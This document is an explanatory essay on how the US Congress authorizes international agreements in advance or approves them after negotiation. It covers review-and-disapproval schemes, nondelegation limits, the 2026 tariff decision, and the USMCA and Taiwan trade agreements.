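# Advance authorization and after-the-fact approval of international agreements by the US Congress

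## What does it mean for Congress to approve an agreement before or after it is negotiated?

The US Constitution describes one way to make international agreements, in which the president makes a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. For most agreements, however, the president relies on an ordinary statute passed by both chambers of Congress. Congress can pass that statute before negotiations begin, which is called ex ante authorization, or it can wait and vote on the finished text, which is called ex post approval. Some laws take a middle course, called review and disapproval, in which the president sends Congress the finished text and the agreement takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress has enacted a law against it.

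Whether Congress approves an agreement before or after it is negotiated determines what members know when they vote and what happens if they never vote. A binding American commitment on artificial intelligence would raise the same choice.

### Four forms of commitment

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. An Article II treaty, named after the part of the Constitution that provides for it, is an agreement the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, is one. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting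 them. The House of Representatives does not vote on Article II treaties.

Every other binding agreement is an executive agreement, and commentators put these at more than 90 percent of the total. They differ in where the president's authority comes from. A sole executive agreement rests on his own constitutional powers, without a statute or treaty behind it; the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was of this kind. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments. How much further the power extends is unclear, especially where Congress objects. A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute passed by both chambers. The form is almost as old as the Constitution: in 1792 the Second Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign postmasters for exchanging letters and packets. (A smaller group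 of executive agreements rests on earlier treaties that provide for follow-up agreements.)

A nonbinding instrument is a political commitment between governments that creates no obligation under international law. Such commitments can still be important, as with the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on territorial integrity, human rights and other matters. The executive branch maintains that it needs no permission from Congress to make nonbinding commitments. Senators have disputed this, most sharply over promises of military help, but the resolution the Senate passed on the subject in 1969 had no legal effect.

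Some agreements do not fit neatly into these categories. The Obama administration defended its power to join the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement partly by arguing that existing statutes let it carry out the agreement, although none expressly authorized it to conclude one. The Congressional Research Service calls trade agreements with mixed or uncertain legal foundations "hybrid" agreements, and some members of Congress doubt that the Constitution permits them.

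### Before, after and in between

In ex ante authorization, Congress first passes a statute allowing future agreements on some subject. Agency officials then negotiate with their counterparts abroad, and the agreement typically binds the United States once both sides sign. The officials may consult Congress during negotiations but usually don't have to. An early example is a commercial agreement that the president made under the tariff act of 1897. In 1912, the Supreme Court described it as an international compact authorized by Congress, even though it lacked the "dignity" of a Senate-approved treaty.

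How much Congress decides in advance varies widely. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) contrasts the Foreign Assistance Act, under which the president may furnish military assistance "on such terms and conditions as he may determine", with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows data-sharing agreements only with countries that meet detailed requirements on privacy and civil liberties. Sometimes the statute does not explicitly grant power to make agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) gives the example of an agreement with Canada on flood risks in the Columbia River Basin, for which the State Department cited an existing treaty and an appropriations law.

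The United States relies heavily on advance authorization. In *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway estimated that sole executive agreements made up only about a fifth of the executive agreements concluded between 1990 and 2000, and that most of the rest relied on authority Congress had granted in advance. Her split is rough because no public source then gave the legal basis of each agreement, so she sorted them largely by title. The State Department has since begun to publish the legal basis, and the Congressional Research Service found that the department cited statutes more than any other authority in its reports through October 2025.

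Under ex post approval, the president negotiates and signs an agreement, then asks Congress to approve it by statute. Congress approved the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, the successor to the North American Free Trade Agreement, this way in 2020. Such votes are rare. Hathaway found only nine agreements approved ex post between 1980 and 2000, compared with 375 Article II treaties and more than three thousand other executive agreements, though she thought she had probably missed several agreements approved ex post. Congress can also combine the two methods by authorizing the president in advance to negotiate and sign an agreement while reserving a vote on the result. Trade promotion authority, a law whose latest version expired in 2021, did this for trade agreements.

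A review-and-disapproval scheme needs no such vote. The best-known is section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs civil nuclear cooperation. The "123 agreement" with the United Arab Emirates entered into force under it. In that agreement, the Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

| Form | Does Congress see the text before it acts? | Default rule: what happens if Congress does nothing? | Who must assemble a majority? |
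|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante authorization | No, because there is no text yet | Once the statute is in place, each agreement can take effect | Supporters, once, to pass the statute; after that, opponents, to repeal or narrow it |
| Ex post approval | Yes | The agreement does not take effect | Supporters, for each agreement |
| Review-and-disapproval scheme | Yes | The agreement takes effect after the waiting period | Opponents, for each agreement |

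The default rule matters so much because Congress usually does nothing. Most bills die without a final vote, and there is little reason to expect agreements on obscure subjects to fare better. Whoever needs Congress to act therefore starts at a disadvantage, which means the president under ex post approval and the agreement's opponents under a review scheme.

Congress can change whether an agreement takes effect by default without changing the rest of the review process. A nuclear agreement that meets all the usual requirements of section 123 takes effect unless Congress enacts a disapproval. Senator Edward Markey's bill, the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026*, would instead require a joint resolution of approval for any such agreement with Saudi Arabia. Members would read the same text, but the agreement's supporters, rather than its opponents, would have to find the votes.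 Section 123 already reverses the default in one case. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that if the president exempts an agreement from any of the law's nonproliferation requirements, it cannot enter into force until Congress approves it. CRS calls laws with either default "report-and-wait," so readers cannot infer from the label which side must find the votes.

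### Resolutions, vetoes and deadlines

Congress expresses approval or disapproval through a resolution. *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (Hudiburg 2025) distinguishes joint resolutions from concurrent ones. A joint resolution passes both chambers in identical form and goes to the president to sign or veto; once enacted, it has the force of law. A concurrent resolution also passes both chambers, but it never goes to the president and is not law. Congress uses concurrent resolutions mostly for its own affairs, such as adjournments and the annual budget plan.

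The type of resolution a review statute requires strongly affects Congress's ability to block an agreement. A president who has just concluded an agreement will normally veto a joint resolution against it. Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, according to USAFacts' *Joint resolution definition*. Many older laws avoided this problem with the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive act without the president's signature. The Supreme Court held the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. The House's rulebook, the *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, cautions readers to interpret the remaining provisions for simple or concurrent resolutions in light of that case. Congress has since amended several of these laws to require joint resolutions, according to the chapter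 on *Statutory Legislative Procedures*.

A deadline creates a further difficulty, since a committee can kill a resolution just by leaving it alone until time runs out. Expedited procedures, also known as "fast track", are rules written into a statute to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures*, from 2003, describes how a complete set works:

- The committee gets a time limit. If it misses the limit, it loses the measure, either automatically or through a special motion.
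- The measure then has a privileged path to the floor, where members may not amend it and can debate it only briefly.
- If the other chamber has passed an identical measure, that one gets prompt consideration too.

The arrangement may fail if any of these pieces is missing. Two trade bills in the 105th Congress (1997–98) would have limited debate and barred amendments on certain resolutions, but would also have let committees decline to act on them. The fast track would therefore have helped only resolutions that the committees already wanted to pass. CRS suspects that the committees did this on purpose. Even a complete set secures only a vote, which the measure can still lose. Each chamber also keeps its constitutional power over its own rules, so it can waive or change the procedures at any time, even though they are written into law.

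### Why review schemes are hard to classify

A nuclear cooperation agreement, or 123 agreement, resembles both ex ante authorization and ex post approval. The president's authority to conclude one comes from a statute that Congress first passed in 1954 and tightened in 1978, which suggests ex ante authorization. But if Congress acts on the agreement at all, it acts on a finished text, as it does under ex post approval. Kerr and Nikitin accurately call 123 agreements congressional-executive agreements that require congressional review, but this description does not classify them as either ex ante or ex post.

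Officials and scholars classify review schemes in different ways. The State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, in a passage dated September 2006, lists them separately. It says the president may conclude an agreement on the basis of existing legislation, subject to legislation that Congress has yet to adopt, or upon the failure of Congress to adopt a disapproving resolution in time. The passage still includes concurrent resolutions, 23 years after *Chadha*. An older State Department text, in a web archive from 2004, had only the first two options. Hathaway counted the nuclear agreement with China among her nine ex post agreements because Congress expressly approved it in a 1985 statute. Her table of agreements made by the president alone has 167 entries on atomic energy, presumably including some section 123 agreements that Congress allowed to take effect by not acting. Her approach can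 therefore put agreements made under the same section of the same law in different categories.

To understand a review scheme, it is more useful to look at what happens if Congress does nothing than at whether the scheme is labeled advance or after-the-fact approval. If Congress does nothing, the agreement takes effect without a vote on it, just as it would under an advance authorization. But under a review scheme, members have the text while they can still act on it. How much that matters depends on what one wants Congress to be able to do.

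### What counts as control

Congress's control over an international agreement consists of the ability to shape its terms, to stop it, and to know what was agreed. Congress can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it has little power over agreements if it receives every text but cannot block any of them. A tightly drafted authorization may let Congress fix the main terms in advance, even if hardly any member ever reads the resulting agreements.

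Congress shapes the terms of an agreement chiefly by writing conditions into a statute, as in the CLOUD Act, or by setting objectives for negotiators. The constitutional limits on this power are disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, contends that Congress cannot dictate the time, scope or objectives of negotiations. In the office's view, Congress may offer the president a fast-track vote in return for pursuing its objectives, but he may decline the offer and negotiate for something else.

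Congress always has the formal power to stop an agreement by repealing the authority it granted, but it may not be able to do so in practice. Hathaway argues that advance authority has proved nearly impossible to revoke, partly because the president can veto the repeal. A fair measure of Congress's power to stop an agreement is therefore how many votes opponents need and whether they can get a vote before the agreement takes effect.

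Congress's knowledge of international agreements depends mostly on the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, or Case Act. It originally required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days after they entered into force, which was too late for Congress to influence them. Since a 2022 amendment, the act has required monthly lists and texts of all agreements that the executive branch signed or otherwise finalized in the previous month, with the legal authority for each. The amendment also covers nonbinding instruments for the first time, if they could significantly affect foreign policy or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks about them in writing. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* calls that extension important, and it has already had some effect. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate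 Foreign Relations Committee used the written-request provision to seek the arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report. But the duty to report nonbinding instruments does not cover those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which leaves a large gap in reporting on security matters.

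## How broad may an advance authorization be under the Constitution?

A statute that authorizes agreements in advance has to describe them before their texts exist, so Congress is tempted to write it broadly. The Constitution sets some limit. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress cannot give that power away, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine has done little to restrain statutes about foreign affairs. The greater risk for a president who relies on an old, vague statute is that a court will find Congress never granted the power he claims. President Trump's emergency tariffs failed for that reason in February 2026.

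### The intelligible principle test

Congress may let the executive branch decide how to carry out a law, but it may not give away its power to make law. To tell the two apart, courts ask whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. Justice Elena Kagan explained the test in her majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear what general policy the official should pursue and where the official's authority ends. Courts and the public must also be able to tell whether the official has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, so it must say more about a power that affects the whole economy than about the definition of a "country elevator" for grain.

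Most statutes easily satisfy the constitutional limit on how much power Congress may delegate. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two grants of power to the president for exceeding that limit, one over shipments of oil and the other over codes of conduct for entire industries. It has not struck down a grant to the executive branch for that reason since.

*Consumers' Research* concerned the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The challengers argued that a statute delegating the power to tax must set a maximum amount or rate. The Court refused, by six votes to three, to create a special rule for taxes. This matters for trade agreements because a tariff is a tax, so Congress can apparently authorize the president to change tariffs without capping them. However, a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that all three main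 opinions stressed that the guidance Congress gives must be proportionate to the power it grants. Lower courts could build on that principle.

### Why courts allow more in foreign affairs

The test comes from a tariff case, and the Court had been lenient about tariffs even before it. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a law that let the president impose duties on certain goods from countries whose own duties he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court upheld the law because Congress had already fixed the duties and the president only had to decide whether the conditions for them existed. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a law that told the president to adjust duties, within limits, to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion introduced the phrase "intelligible principle".

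*United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) went further. Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Court upheld this grant of power even on the assumption that it would be invalid in domestic affairs. It reasoned that Congress must often allow the president discretion in foreign affairs that would be unacceptable at home. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, gave two reasons for this leniency: the president has constitutional powers of his own in foreign affairs, and he has to respond to threats and diplomatic problems that keep changing.

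The facts of *Curtiss-Wright* were much narrower than its language. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the 1934 arms law covered one class of goods and two countries, and required a specific finding and consultation with other governments in the Americas. In his view, *Curtiss-Wright* does not show that Congress can hand over all its powers that touch on foreign affairs.

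The *Star-Kist* decision of 1959 is probably the most direct ruling on advance authorization of trade agreements. A 1934 trade statute let the president cut duties by up to half in exchange for concessions from other countries. Star-Kist Foods, a tuna canner, objected to the lower duty on imported tuna that resulted from an agreement with Iceland. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held that Congress had given the president enough guidance, relying partly on the extra latitude for delegation in foreign affairs. However, this was a specialized appeals court, and in 2026 the Supreme Court gave little weight to its 1975 decision upholding President Nixon's import surcharge.

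Early practice also supports broad grants, though the justices disagree about how much. Justice Clarence Thomas cites a 1794 law that let President Washington stop ships from leaving American ports whenever he thought public safety required it, provided Congress was not in session. Gorsuch replies that the House in the Second Congress refused, on nondelegation grounds, to give the president broad discretion to choose postal routes. But the same Congress passed the 1792 law on arrangements with foreign postmasters. Its members may have worried less about delegation in foreign matters, or they may have cared more about postal routes than about foreign mail.

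Even the justices who favor a stricter nondelegation doctrine have suggested that it may apply less strictly to foreign affairs. Gorsuch's dissent in *Consumers' Research*, which Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito joined, argued for tighter limits on delegating the power to tax, but acknowledged in a footnote that tariffs might be different from domestic taxes. In *Learning Resources*, Thomas argued, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the doctrine covers only rules under which the government can take someone's life, liberty or property. He reasoned that importing goods is a privilege, so Congress can freely delegate control over it. Gorsuch objected that under this theory Congress could also hand over its powers to borrow money and declare war, perhaps permanently.

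Under current law, a statute that specifies the purpose of the agreements it authorizes and sets some limits on them is very likely to survive a nondelegation challenge.

### The tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other measures, after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025, Trump used this language to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

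On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that when Congress lets the president impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits. One trade law, for example, caps a temporary surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days. The government could not name a statute in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax, and no earlier president had used the act to impose a tariff.

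The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an official who claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court had used it to reject domestic measures, including a plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt, but never before in a case about foreign affairs.

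| Justices | Did the act authorize the tariffs? | Should the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, at least to tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No; ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Not in foreign affairs; the authorization was clear in any case |

Roberts reasoned that the president has no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs, so their effect on foreign relations gave no reason to relax the doctrine. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers. Gorsuch wrote that it may have less force where the president and Congress both have constitutional authority. Kavanaugh thought this distinction unworkable because nobody has settled which powers belong to the president independently. He preferred to read foreign affairs statutes as written, without a presumption against the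 president.

Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, and The Regulatory Review describes it as "more tenuous" after the decision. That should not reassure a president much, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reject the doctrine and still ruled against the president. Kagan read the statute in context, with some common sense about how Congress usually delegates, and asked whether Congress had ever granted such a power before. Roberts relied on many of the same considerations. A president with a weak textual argument could again lose the votes of all six justices who ruled against the president, whether or not they apply the doctrine.

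### What happened to the legal basis of the trade deals

Trump had used the tariffs as leverage for deals with China, Britain, Japan and other trading partners, typically by imposing or threatening a tariff and then lowering it in return for a promise. On February 6, 2026, two weeks before the decision, he reduced a tariff on India because, according to the government, India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. The government told the Court that agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion.

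The same statute therefore had to support both the threat and the American concession. The provision the government relied on does not mention trade agreements, and the administration made the 2025 deals without asking Congress to approve them. Trump's order applied the "reciprocal" tariffs despite existing trade agreements, in effect using a general emergency power to raise duties on countries that already had such agreements with the United States.

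The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in its memo *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* that the decision removed the legal basis for the emergency tariffs, including the "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every trading partner. Countries that had made concessions to get a lower emergency tariff no longer faced any lawful emergency tariff. But the Court ruled only on the tariffs and did not cancel any deal. Some deals had little legal force to begin with. Britain and the United States, for example, stated in the text they published in May 2025 that theirs was not legally binding. Kavanaugh warned that the ruling could create uncertainty about the agreements and that refunding the tariffs already collected would probably be a "mess".

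He also thought the president could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws. These come with conditions, which is largely why the emergency act was so attractive:

- Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the temporary surcharge of up to 15 percent, to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits.
- Section 301 of the same act requires an investigation and a finding that a foreign country's practices burden American commerce.
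- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 requires a finding by the Commerce Department that imports of a particular product threaten national security.

A president could probably rebuild much of his leverage this way, but he would need separate findings for different countries and products. Roberts noted the conditions and declined to speculate about whether such tariffs would be lawful.

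### Too much delegation, or none?

Suppose an old statute lets an agency "cooperate" with foreign governments on some technology, and the president cites it to support an agreement that limits what American companies may build. Opponents could argue either that Congress may not delegate so much power or that it did not delegate this power. Gorsuch relied on this distinction in answering Thomas, reasoning that even if Congress could give away its entire tariff power, a court would still have to decide whether it had done so.

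The first argument is that the statute itself is invalid. If it succeeds, Congress cannot save the president's action just by wording the statute more clearly. It must also supply standards to guide him. Other actions under the same grant become vulnerable too. In *Learning Resources*, Kavanaugh warned that the challengers' nondelegation argument would have defeated the tariffs even if the act had explicitly authorized them, and would have endangered asset freezes and embargoes as well. No justice relied on the nondelegation argument.

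The second argument would require a much narrower ruling. A court would reject only one use of the statute, and Congress could still grant the power by saying so clearly. This argument would also be the stronger one in the case of the technology agreement, because the president would be claiming a major new power under an old statute, as with the tariffs, and using it to restrict people at home. His case would be weaker still if he were trying to avoid detailed laws that Congress had passed on the same subject.

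The government would have two decent replies. One is that agreements involve the president's own power to negotiate, which Gorsuch mentions in describing how the two branches' powers overlap. This would probably help defend a promise to exchange information or hold joint exercises. It would much less clearly help defend binding rules for private companies, since the power to negotiate with a foreign government does not obviously include the power to regulate Americans.

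The other reply relies on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). President Reagan had suspended Americans' claims against Iran in US courts as part of the settlement that freed American hostages in Iran. The Court found that neither the emergency powers act nor an older law on hostages specifically authorized the suspension. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had passed related laws and had long accepted presidents' settlements of such claims. Roberts called the decision "exceedingly narrow" in 2026. The decision is most helpful to a president who is doing something presidents have done for decades, so it would offer little support for a new kind of commitment.

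### Who can take an agreement to court

Courts can consider either argument only if someone can sue. A plaintiff in federal court generally has to show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court can remedy. Tariffs make this fairly easy, because importers have to pay them. The successful challengers in 2026 were five small businesses and twelve states. Two other businesses won the same legal point but had their case dismissed because they had sued in a federal district court instead of the Court of International Trade. Star-Kist, by contrast, was a domestic competitor harmed by a tariff cut.

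Most agreements do not produce such plaintiffs. Hathaway's examples are an agreement with Latvia on preventing nuclear smuggling and one with Malta on drug trafficking at sea. Even if the statute authorizing a smuggling agreement is too vague, it is hard to find anyone who has lost money because two governments promised to cooperate. Many provisions are also not self-executing. Mulligan explains that such provisions bind the United States internationally but create no rights that people can enforce in American courts.

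Members of Congress usually cannot sue to challenge an agreement. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members could not sue merely because a law had reduced Congress's power. Courts may also treat the dispute as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2001, a federal appeals court refused on that ground to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as an Article II treaty. Hathaway argues that judges' reluctance to intervene in foreign affairs has left presidents almost unchecked in using their advance authority. The tariff case shows that judges will intervene when an action costs importers billions of dollars. When an agreement doesn't cost any particular person or company money, the executive branch's own lawyers usually make the final decision about whether the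 statute is broad enough to authorize it.

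## How does approval after negotiation work, and what does it cost?

When Congress votes on a finished agreement, nobody has to determine whether a decades-old statute is broad enough to cover it. The drawback is that the agreement goes through a second round of politics in Congress after the negotiators have finished. Most examples are trade agreements, although Congress has also voted to approve a few nuclear agreements.

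### From signature to entry into force

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) went through the usual steps:

1. The leaders of the three countries signed the text on November 30, 2018. This signature did not yet bind the United States.
2. The Trump administration sent Congress the final text and an implementing bill in December 2019.
3. Committees in both chambers considered the bill. Trade bills go mainly to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, but several other Senate committees handled parts of this one.
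4. The House passed the bill 385–41 on December 19, and the Senate passed it 89–10 on January 16, 2020.
5. President Trump signed it into law on January 29.
6. The agreement entered into force on July 1, 2020, after the three governments had notified one another that they were ready.

Fast-track rules barred members from amending the bill, so anyone who wanted a different agreement had to get it changed before the president submitted it. House Democrats were in a position to do this because they took control of the chamber in January 2019, five weeks after the signing. For most of that year they negotiated with Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative, who then had to persuade Canada and Mexico. On December 10, 2019, the three governments signed a protocol amending their own agreement. These were among the main changes:

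- The United States gained a fast procedure for challenging individual Mexican factories that deny workers their union rights, with penalties on the factory's goods.
- A government could no longer block a dispute by refusing to let a panel form.
- The three governments dropped a rule guaranteeing makers of biologic drugs at least ten years of protection from certain competitors.

The drug rule would not have required a change in American law, which already gave biologics 12 years of protection. Democrats objected that the rule would make it harder for a later Congress to shorten that period.

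### Approving an agreement and carrying it out

An implementing bill usually approves the agreement, which allows the president to bring it into force, and changes any domestic laws that conflict with it. For example, the statutes for the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization approved the agreements and rewrote tariff and trade laws to match.

For Article II treaties, Senate consent and implementing legislation are often separate steps. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but the United States had still not ratified it when Hathaway (2008) surveyed the treaty process in *Treaties' End*, because Congress had never passed the necessary legislation. Supporters of such a treaty need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve it and then majorities in both chambers to pass the legislation.

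Presidents have tended to conclude that agreements requiring no change in domestic law don't need a vote in Congress. In December 2022, Senator Ron Wyden and 20 colleagues from both parties argued in a letter to President Biden that this confuses carrying out an agreement with having the power to make one. They said a binding trade agreement uses powers that the Constitution gives to Congress and limits what Congress can later enact, even if no existing law has to change. The biologics rule is a good example of their concern.

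### The Taiwan agreement of 2023

The senators were writing about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of Asian trade talks, but the dispute peaked over a trade agreement with Taiwan. The United States and Taiwan signed it on June 1, 2023, through the unofficial offices that handle their relations. It covered customs procedures, regulatory practice, licensing of services, corruption and small businesses, and did not cut tariffs.

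The administration maintained that the agreement could take effect without a vote. *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement and Congress Enacts Law* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, describes the reasoning administration officials had given for the Asian talks. They cited a statute on the duties of the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) and noted that the office had made numerous agreements on that authority alone over at least 30 years. Instead of a vote, they offered members of Congress briefings and early access to texts.

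Congress supported the agreement but rejected the legal theory behind it. The House passed an approval bill by voice vote on June 21 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on July 18, so no member recorded a dissent. The *United States-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade First Agreement Implementation Act* (2023) approves the agreement in one sentence. Before the agreement could enter into force, the president had to report to the trade committees, answer their written questions and certify that Taiwan was ready to comply. These steps took at least 60 days.

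Most of the act's demands concerned later agreements with Taiwan:

- USTR had to show the committees American proposals before sharing them with Taiwan, and Taiwanese proposals within three days of receiving them.
- The committees had at least four business days after a briefing to comment before USTR could send texts to Taiwan. Two senior committee members from different parties could jointly extend the wait for an American proposal to 15 business days.
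- Designated members of Congress who attended a negotiating round had to be part of the US delegation, with daily briefings.
- No later agreement could take effect until the president had published its text, at least 60 days before entering into it, and Congress had passed a law expressly approving it.

President Biden (2023), in *Statement on Signing the United States-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade First Agreement*, objected to the first three demands as an intrusion on his power to negotiate. He also argued that letting two members extend a waiting period violated *INS v. Chadha*, the 1983 decision against the legislative veto. He said his administration would treat the requirements as nonbinding wherever they infringed on his negotiating power. He did not single out the requirement for an approval law, which applies only after the talks. A USTR official later said the office still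 expected to be able to follow the act's provisions.

The administration also complied with the conditions on the first agreement. USTR sent Congress the certification, the two sides exchanged notices, and the agreement entered into force in December 2024. Congress had not changed the text, which the two sides had signed before either chamber voted. It gained a precedent and, on paper at least, much more influence over the next agreement. Since the act covers only Taiwan, the same argument can arise again over an agreement with any other country.

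### The case for a vote on the text

Hathaway, probably the best-known advocate of after-the-fact approval, compares it separately with Article II treaties and with advance authorization.

Hathaway's 2008 article argues that statutes approved after negotiation should replace nearly all Article II treaties. Its first reason is democratic legitimacy. International agreements now deal with taxes, education and other domestic matters, yet the treaty process leaves out the House, the chamber that best reflects the population. In the Senate, a third of the members plus one can stop a treaty, and she calculated that those senators might represent only about 8 percent of Americans. The Senate rarely votes a treaty down, but many treaties never reach a vote. In January 2008, 48 were waiting in the Senate, the oldest since 1949.

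The second, legal reason is that a single statute can both approve an agreement and make it enforceable in US courts. If a treaty is not self-executing, courts will not enforce it until Congress passes a law to implement it, as the Supreme Court had just confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas*.

In her 2009 article, Hathaway thinks advance authorization satisfies the form of cooperation between the branches without the substance. Members of Congress who voted for an agreement are likely to feel responsible for funding it and carrying it out, while those who inherited an authorization from the 1950s may not. She also expects later presidents to be more reluctant to abandon an agreement that Congress approved. Foreign governments sometimes seem to agree. In 2008, Libya insisted that Congress enact a statute approving its claims settlement with the United States.

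This is mostly an argument from incentives, and her claim that agreements approved after negotiation are automatically enforceable federal law is too strong. In the Taiwan act, Congress provided that any part of the agreement inconsistent with American law has no effect, and that only the US government can sue under it. When Congress votes on an agreement, it can give the agreement full force in the courts or approve it while withholding that force.

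In the 1990s, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued that the treaty process is the only way the Constitution provides to make such agreements, and that Congress could not create another by statute. Williams, in *Text and Structure in Historical Context*, rejects that view but warns that a court that accepted it could badly disrupt America's ability to keep its promises. The risk looks small because no lower court has struck down a congressional-executive agreement and the Supreme Court has never taken up the question.

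### Delay, reopened deals and scarce time

Hathaway concedes that requiring a vote makes the process slower and more cumbersome. The USMCA entered into force 19 months after it was signed, and more than 12 of those months passed before the protocol that satisfied House Democrats. But Congress can act quickly. It passed the Taiwan bill within seven weeks of the signing, and most of the delay came after that vote. Hathaway also points out that agreements rarely need to be made as fast as military decisions, and that a president can make a temporary agreement in an emergency.

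Reopening a signed text is a more serious problem. The foreign government has already made its concessions, and may have defended them at home. Mexico's Senate approved the USMCA in June 2019, then had to vote again in December on changes the US House had demanded. A government that expects this has good reason to hold back concessions in the first round, or to decide that talks aren't worth the trouble. Hathaway acknowledges both possibilities, but answers that other countries, more than anyone, want an agreement the United States will keep. That seems right about agreements that are likely to pass, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears it will make painful concessions and get nothing.

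A vote also gives power to whoever controls the last few votes needed. Ex post approval requires only simple majorities, but a filibuster raises the Senate threshold to 60 votes unless special rules prevent it. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, estimates in *Rational Treaties* (2011) that senators from roughly the 20 smallest states, with about 10 percent of the population, could sustain a filibuster. The committees involved also differ. All Article II treaties go through the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, while bills approving other agreements usually go to committees that specialize in the subject, which may be closer to the affected industries.

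It is hard to say whether the 2019 changes to the USMCA were a case of capture by small groups. Labor unions pressed for stronger enforcement and got it. But the drug industry lost a protection it wanted, and the lopsided votes suggest the changes had broad appeal.

The strongest objection to requiring a vote on every agreement is that Congress lacks the floor time. The United States was making more than 300 executive agreements a year when Hathaway wrote, and she considered separate votes on all of them impractical, if not impossible. She would therefore have agencies handle most routine agreements administratively, publishing drafts and taking comments before concluding them. She would send an agreement to Congress if it needed new legislation, and usually if the United States could not leave on less than a year's notice or if many members asked for a vote.

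She proposes extending fast-track rules beyond trade to these agreements. The Trade Act of 1974 gave committees 45 days and then required a House vote within 15 more. Congress could also approve uncontroversial agreements in batches, after removing any that a majority of both chambers wanted to consider separately. Batches would save time, but members would probably read few of the agreements in them, so a batch vote might give Congress little more than the chance to notice a problem that someone else had found.

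### How a later vote changes the bargaining

Having to win a vote in Congress can help American negotiators. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a negotiator often gains power from being visibly unable to make concessions. If the president can accept anything, the other side will press for the worst terms he would tolerate, but when Congress has to approve the result, he can credibly say that some terms would never pass.

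The political scientist Robert Putnam later described such talks as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government and with domestic groups at the same time. The negotiator's "win set" is the set of agreements that could win approval at home. A smaller win set may force the other side to give more, but if the two countries' win sets no longer overlap, they cannot reach a deal. President Carter used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal negotiations when he wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger the treaty in the Senate.

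According to Hathaway, limits written into an advance authorization send the other side a clear signal but leave little room to adjust. Approval after negotiation is more flexible but less predictable. A skilled negotiator may use the uncertainty to get better terms, but one who misjudges Congress may reach an agreement that never takes effect.

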